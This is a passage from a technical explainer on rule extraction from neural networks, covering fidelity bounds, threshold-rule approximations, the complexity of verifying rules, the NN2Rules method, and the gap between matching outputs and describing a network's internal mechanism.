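| x1 | x2 | x1 + x2 | Network's class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.55 | 0.90 | 1.45 | 1 |
| 0.60 | 0.70 | 1.30 | 1 |
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 1.20 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 0.45 | 1.35 | 1 |

The rule agrees with the network on all five examples. But if x1 is 0.52 and x2 is 0.44, the sum is 0.96 and the network predicts class 2. The rule fails in a small triangle near the corner (0.5, 0.4), which makes up 1.7 percent of its region. If 20 test examples are drawn uniformly at random from the region, there is a 71 percent chance that they all miss the triangle.

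If a rule agrees with the network on n random examples from its region, we can be 95 percent confident that it is wrong on at most about 3/n of inputs there. With 20 examples, that is 15 percent. With only two, the exact figure is 78 percent, so the test provides almost no evidence about rules that cover few examples. We can therefore be much surer of the fidelity of a whole rule set than of the correctness of any one rule in it.

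These limits also assume that future inputs resemble the test examples. Eshbaugh (*Faithful to What?*, 2025) trained a network to predict Californian house prices, using only the middle 80 percent of the income range, and fitted a linear model to the network's predictions. The linear model reproduced about 65 percent of the variance in the network's output within that range, but only 29 percent for the lowest tenth of incomes. Any imitation of a network, including a rule set, could likewise be less accurate on kinds of input it was not tested on.

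### Comparing two inputs with thresholds

Threshold rules cannot exactly describe some functions that a single neuron computes exactly. Zilke gives the example i1 ≥ i2. A neuron with weights 1 and −1 and a threshold of 0 computes this comparison, but in the worst case C4.5 needs a split for every training example.

Suppose both inputs lie between 0 and 1. With three thresholds, we can write:

- IF i1 > 0.25 AND i2 ≤ 0.25 THEN i1 ≥ i2
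- IF i1 > 0.5 AND i2 ≤ 0.5 THEN i1 ≥ i2
- IF i1 > 0.75 AND i2 ≤ 0.75 THEN i1 ≥ i2

These rules are always correct, because each has a threshold that separates the two inputs. Together they cover a staircase below the diagonal i1 = i2. They miss pairs that fall between the same two thresholds, such as i1 = 0.4 and i2 = 0.3. The gaps are four triangles along the diagonal that make up 12.5 percent of the input space.

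With m evenly spaced thresholds, the missed share is 1/(2(m + 1)):

| Rules | Inputs misclassified |
| --- | --- |
| 3 | 12.5% |
| 9 | 5% |
| 49 | 1% |
| 499 | 0.1% |

Moving the steps so that they cross the diagonal roughly halves the error, so 25 rules are enough for 99 percent agreement. But each rule is then wrong for some of the inputs it covers.

No finite set of threshold rules can describe i1 ≥ i2 exactly when the inputs are continuous. Each rule covers a box, and a box that contains only inputs with i1 ≥ i2 can touch the diagonal i1 = i2 at one corner at most, but the diagonal has infinitely many points. Rules can be exact when the inputs have few possible values. In Zilke's letter data, every input is a whole number from 0 to 15, so 16 rules of the form i1 ≥ j AND i2 ≤ j, one for each value of j, describe the comparison exactly.

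The number of rules needed grows with the number of inputs. If a neuron compares the sum of three inputs with a constant, the staircase must run in two directions, and the number of rules grows roughly with the square of the number of steps in each direction.

An oblique rule avoids the staircase by testing a weighted sum. Zilke quotes an example from work on FERNN with the premise 4.6x3 + 4.2x6 − 4.5x7 > −1. Such a rule can match a neuron exactly, but only because it copies the arithmetic that made the network hard to read.

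### How hard it is to check a rule

A rule for a single neuron is easy to check. In the example with x1 + x2 > 1, the smallest sums in the rule's region are just above 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, so the rule can fail. If we raise the threshold on x2 to 0.5, every sum in the region exceeds 1, so the rule holds for all the inputs it covers.

Sebastian Thrun extended this kind of check to whole networks in the 1990s. As Zilke describes it, Thrun's method starts with one example, widens the range of a randomly chosen input, and keeps the wider range only if the analysis still certifies the network's output. The resulting ranges give provably correct rules.

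Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, studies how hard such checks are in general, and asks three questions:

- Do the rules hold for a given network, whatever the input?
- Are the rules consistent, meaning that at least one network could obey them all?
- Are the rules exhaustive, meaning that they leave at most one possible output for every input?

The answers depend on the type of rule. Monotonicity rules state that an output never falls when certain inputs rise. For networks of rectified linear units, Wurm proves:

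| Question | Threshold, oblique and M-of-N rules | Monotonicity rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do they hold? | co-NP-complete | co-NP-complete |
| Are they consistent? | co-NP-hard | always yes |
| Are they exhaustive? | co-NP-hard | always no |

A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class co-NP if every "no" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. When the question is whether a rule holds, a counterexample is such a proof. A co-NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in co-NP, and a co-NP-complete problem is co-NP-hard and also in co-NP. No known algorithm solves these problems in polynomial time, and none exists unless P = NP.

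Wurm proves that checking rules is hard by turning any logical formula of a standard kind into a network. The network's output reaches 1 for some input between 0 and 1 exactly when some assignment makes the formula true. The rule "IF all inputs are between 0 and 1 THEN the output is below 1" therefore holds only if the formula can never be true, and deciding that is co-NP-complete. The rule's premise is simple, so the difficulty comes from the network.

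Wurm's proof also suggests a way to do the check. If we fix which rectified linear units are on, the network becomes a linear function, and a linear program can find a counterexample for that pattern or show that there is none. The difficulty is the number of on/off patterns, which is about a million for 20 hidden neurons and more than 10^74 for the 248 in ECLAIRE's MiniBooNE network.

This is a worst case, and many patterns are impossible or easy to exclude. Gopinath and colleagues used a solver to prove one of Prophecy's rules and part of another. They can also use it to derive input conditions that guarantee a hidden-layer rule is satisfied. They start with all the input values of one example and drop them one at a time, as long as the solver can prove that the remaining values still satisfy the rule. Wurm overlooks both this work and Thrun's in writing that nobody had previously tried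 to verify extracted rules.

Consistency is easier to check for ordinary extracted rules than the table suggests. Wurm allows premises that mix AND, OR and NOT, but if premises contain only ANDs, we can compare the rules two at a time. Two rules conflict if they predict different classes and their ranges overlap for every input variable. Finding inputs that no rule covers remains hard in general, but a default rule covers them.

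The rules from REM-D and ECLAIRE conflict by design, because both methods classify inputs by a vote among the rules. A single rule can be wrong for part of its region while the vote is still right, so a useful check would have to compare the result of the vote with the class the network predicts.

Wurm also proves that if a finite set of threshold, oblique or M-of-N rules is consistent and exhaustive, the network it describes must be constant. Wherever a network's output varies, another network's output can vary slightly differently and still satisfy every rule. For example, the functions x and 1 − x both satisfy the rule "IF x is between 0 and 1 THEN the output is between 0 and 1". This result applies to a network's numerical output, but extracted rules usually predict only the class. The class stays the same over large regions, so rules can determine it exactly if the boundaries are not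 slanted.

### Exact rules from the weights

*NN2Rules* avoids checking altogether by deriving its rules from the weights in exact steps. The method needs categorical inputs, so a numeric input such as age must first become a few ranges, and the network has to be trained on these. It also needs a single output that separates two classes. The method works as follows:

1. For each neuron in the first hidden layer, find partial descriptions of the input that settle whether the neuron is on, whatever the remaining inputs are. If it is on, store its weighted sum as a formula. If it is off, store 0.
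2. For each neuron in the next layer, combine the descriptions from the layer before. Within each combination, all incoming activations are linear formulas over the inputs, so the neuron's weighted sum is one too.
3. Extend each combination with further inputs until it settles whether this neuron is on.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to the output, and keep the descriptions for which the output's weighted sum is positive.

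The paper illustrates this with a network that decides whether a tomato is ripe from its colour (red or yellow) and size (small, medium or big). Each value is an input that is either 0 or 1. Because a tomato has exactly one colour and one size, the two hidden neurons simplify to:

- h1 = max(0, 3·red + medium + big − 3)
- h2 = max(0, red + medium + big − 1)

The network predicts "ripe" if h1 + h2 − 1 is positive. For red tomatoes of medium or big size, both neurons output 1, so the sum is 1. For all others, both output 0, and the sum is −1. This gives two rules:

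- IF red AND medium THEN ripe
- IF red AND big THEN ripe

Fu's KT method also looked for inputs that determine a neuron's state, but it recorded only "on" or "off". NN2Rules keeps the formula for the activation, so it preserves the exact output, whether 0.3 or 7. Every possible input falls under a description for which the formulas are exact, so the rules always predict the same class as the network. This guarantee holds only for rectified linear units. NN2Rules also accepts sigmoid hidden neurons, but it approximates them with an on/off step.

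### What exact agreement costs

Combining descriptions could cause the same combinatorial explosion as term-wise substitution. If each of six neurons has 100 descriptions, there are 10^12 combinations. NN2Rules prevents this by listing the inputs in the same order in every description. Two descriptions are then compatible only if one is the beginning of the other, and a single pass through sorted lists finds all such pairs. Six lists of 100 produce at most 600 combinations before step 3 extends them.

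The fixed order makes the rules longer and more numerous because a rule cannot test the last input without also testing all the earlier ones. On a car-acceptability dataset, expressing a condition on the last input alone would take 432 rules, one for each combination of values of the other five inputs.

The experiments used small networks with hidden layers of six and three neurons. The next table counts the rules for the positive class. The baseline is a simplified version of Trepan that generates no extra examples:

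| Dataset | Possible inputs | All rules | Rules that match training examples | Fidelity of those rules | Fidelity of baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult income | 108,864 | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 94.9% |
| Contraception | 18,432 | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.6% |
| Nursery | 12,960 | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 98.4% |
| Cars | 1,728 | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 95.1% |

The full rule sets have a fidelity of 100 percent, but the one for income has 12,802 rules, too many for a person to read. Keeping only the rules that match training examples shortens the list but no longer guarantees full fidelity. On the car data, dropping 19 rules lowered fidelity by 5.5 points, to slightly below the baseline.

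Exact agreement is most useful for studying a network's mistakes. On the car data, the baseline agreed with the network on 95.1 percent of all test examples but on only 38.5 percent of those the network got wrong. The percentages are consistent with a test set containing only 13 mistakes, so the 38.5 percent figure is imprecise. On the nursery data, the shortened rule set agreed with the network on 53.1 percent of the network's mistakes, compared with 87.5 percent for the baseline. The 38 rules missing from the shortened set evidently covered many of the inputs the network got wrong.

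The paper gives no running times, and its datasets are small enough for a simpler method. For the income data, a computer could run the network on all 108,864 possible inputs and fit a decision tree to the outputs. A tree that matched every output would also have perfect fidelity. Using the weights is necessary only when there are too many possible inputs to list, and in that case there may also be too many exact rules to manage.

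The same problem arises with random forests. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), an algorithm from 2020 can turn a random forest into the smallest single tree that makes identical predictions, but even deciding whether a given tree matches a forest is NP-hard. The survey suggests requiring exact agreement only for plausible inputs, such as those in regions that contain data.

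### Matching outputs and describing a computation

Perfect agreement between the rules and the network shows only that their answers match. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls this behavioural faithfulness and distinguishes it from explanatory faithfulness, which requires the steps of an explanation to match the network's internal mechanisms. A list of the network's answers to all 1,728 possible car inputs would have perfect fidelity but would not describe how the network reaches them.

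Two networks can also compute the same function in different ways. Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, give a small example, where ReLU(z) stands for max(0, z):

- ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x)), which has two hidden layers
- ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), which has one

Two different networks can both output 0 when x is negative, x when it is between 0 and 1, and 1 when it is above 1. Any rules from x to the output have the same fidelity to both networks, so we cannot use fidelity to tell which network produced the answers. Zhang and Bölcskei's extraction method keeps this information by storing an exact formula for each neuron in terms of the previous layer.

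Fidelity is still arguably evidence about the network's computation. Rules that often disagree with the network cannot be a correct account of it, so requiring high fidelity rules out many wrong accounts. The evidence is stronger if the rules also repeat the network's mistakes on new examples, since the data alone would not lead them to the same errors. It is stronger still if intermediate rules correctly predict the activations in every layer, because the rules must then match the network at many points inside it.

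*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) compares a recurrent network, whose units feed back into one another, with a feedforward chain that has the same input-output behaviour. No number of trials that only set the input and read the output could distinguish the two, but recording a single internal unit distinguished them at odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

However, recordings of a network's internal activations do not always identify a single correct set of rules. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR perfectly. It finds many different parts of the network that each reproduce this behaviour perfectly, and several valid interpretations of any one part.

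An approximation with high overall fidelity can also miss the part of the network's computation that matters most. In another of Eshbaugh's experiments, a linear model reproduced 92 percent of the variance in a network's predictions of medical costs. The network explained 87 percent of the variance in the actual costs, but the linear model imitating it explained only 67 percent, while a linear model fitted directly to the data explained 78 percent. Rules can also match a network while relying on different, correlated inputs, as noted in the work on CGXplain's feature alignment.

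A more direct test is to change something inside the network and see whether the rules predict the effect. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) adds such an intervention to its three tests of agreement, to exclude rules that match a model only when nothing inside it has been changed.

Intervening on a neuron can reveal a disagreement between an extracted rule and the network, as the made-up network from the DeepRED example shows. Its output for class 1 is h2,1 + 0.1·h2,2, and it predicts class 1 if this exceeds 0.6. The extracted rule is IF h2,1 > 0.6 THEN class 1. For the input (0.9, 0.1), both neurons output 0.8. If we lower h2,1 to 0.55 without changing h2,2, the rule no longer predicts class 1, but the network still does because its output is 0.63.

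One weakness of interventions is that they can test a rule on values that no real input produces. In this network, h2,2 can never exceed h2,1, so no real input produces 0.55 and 0.8 together. Someone who cares only about inputs that can occur might reasonably ignore this failure, although, as noted earlier, the rule also misses some real inputs.
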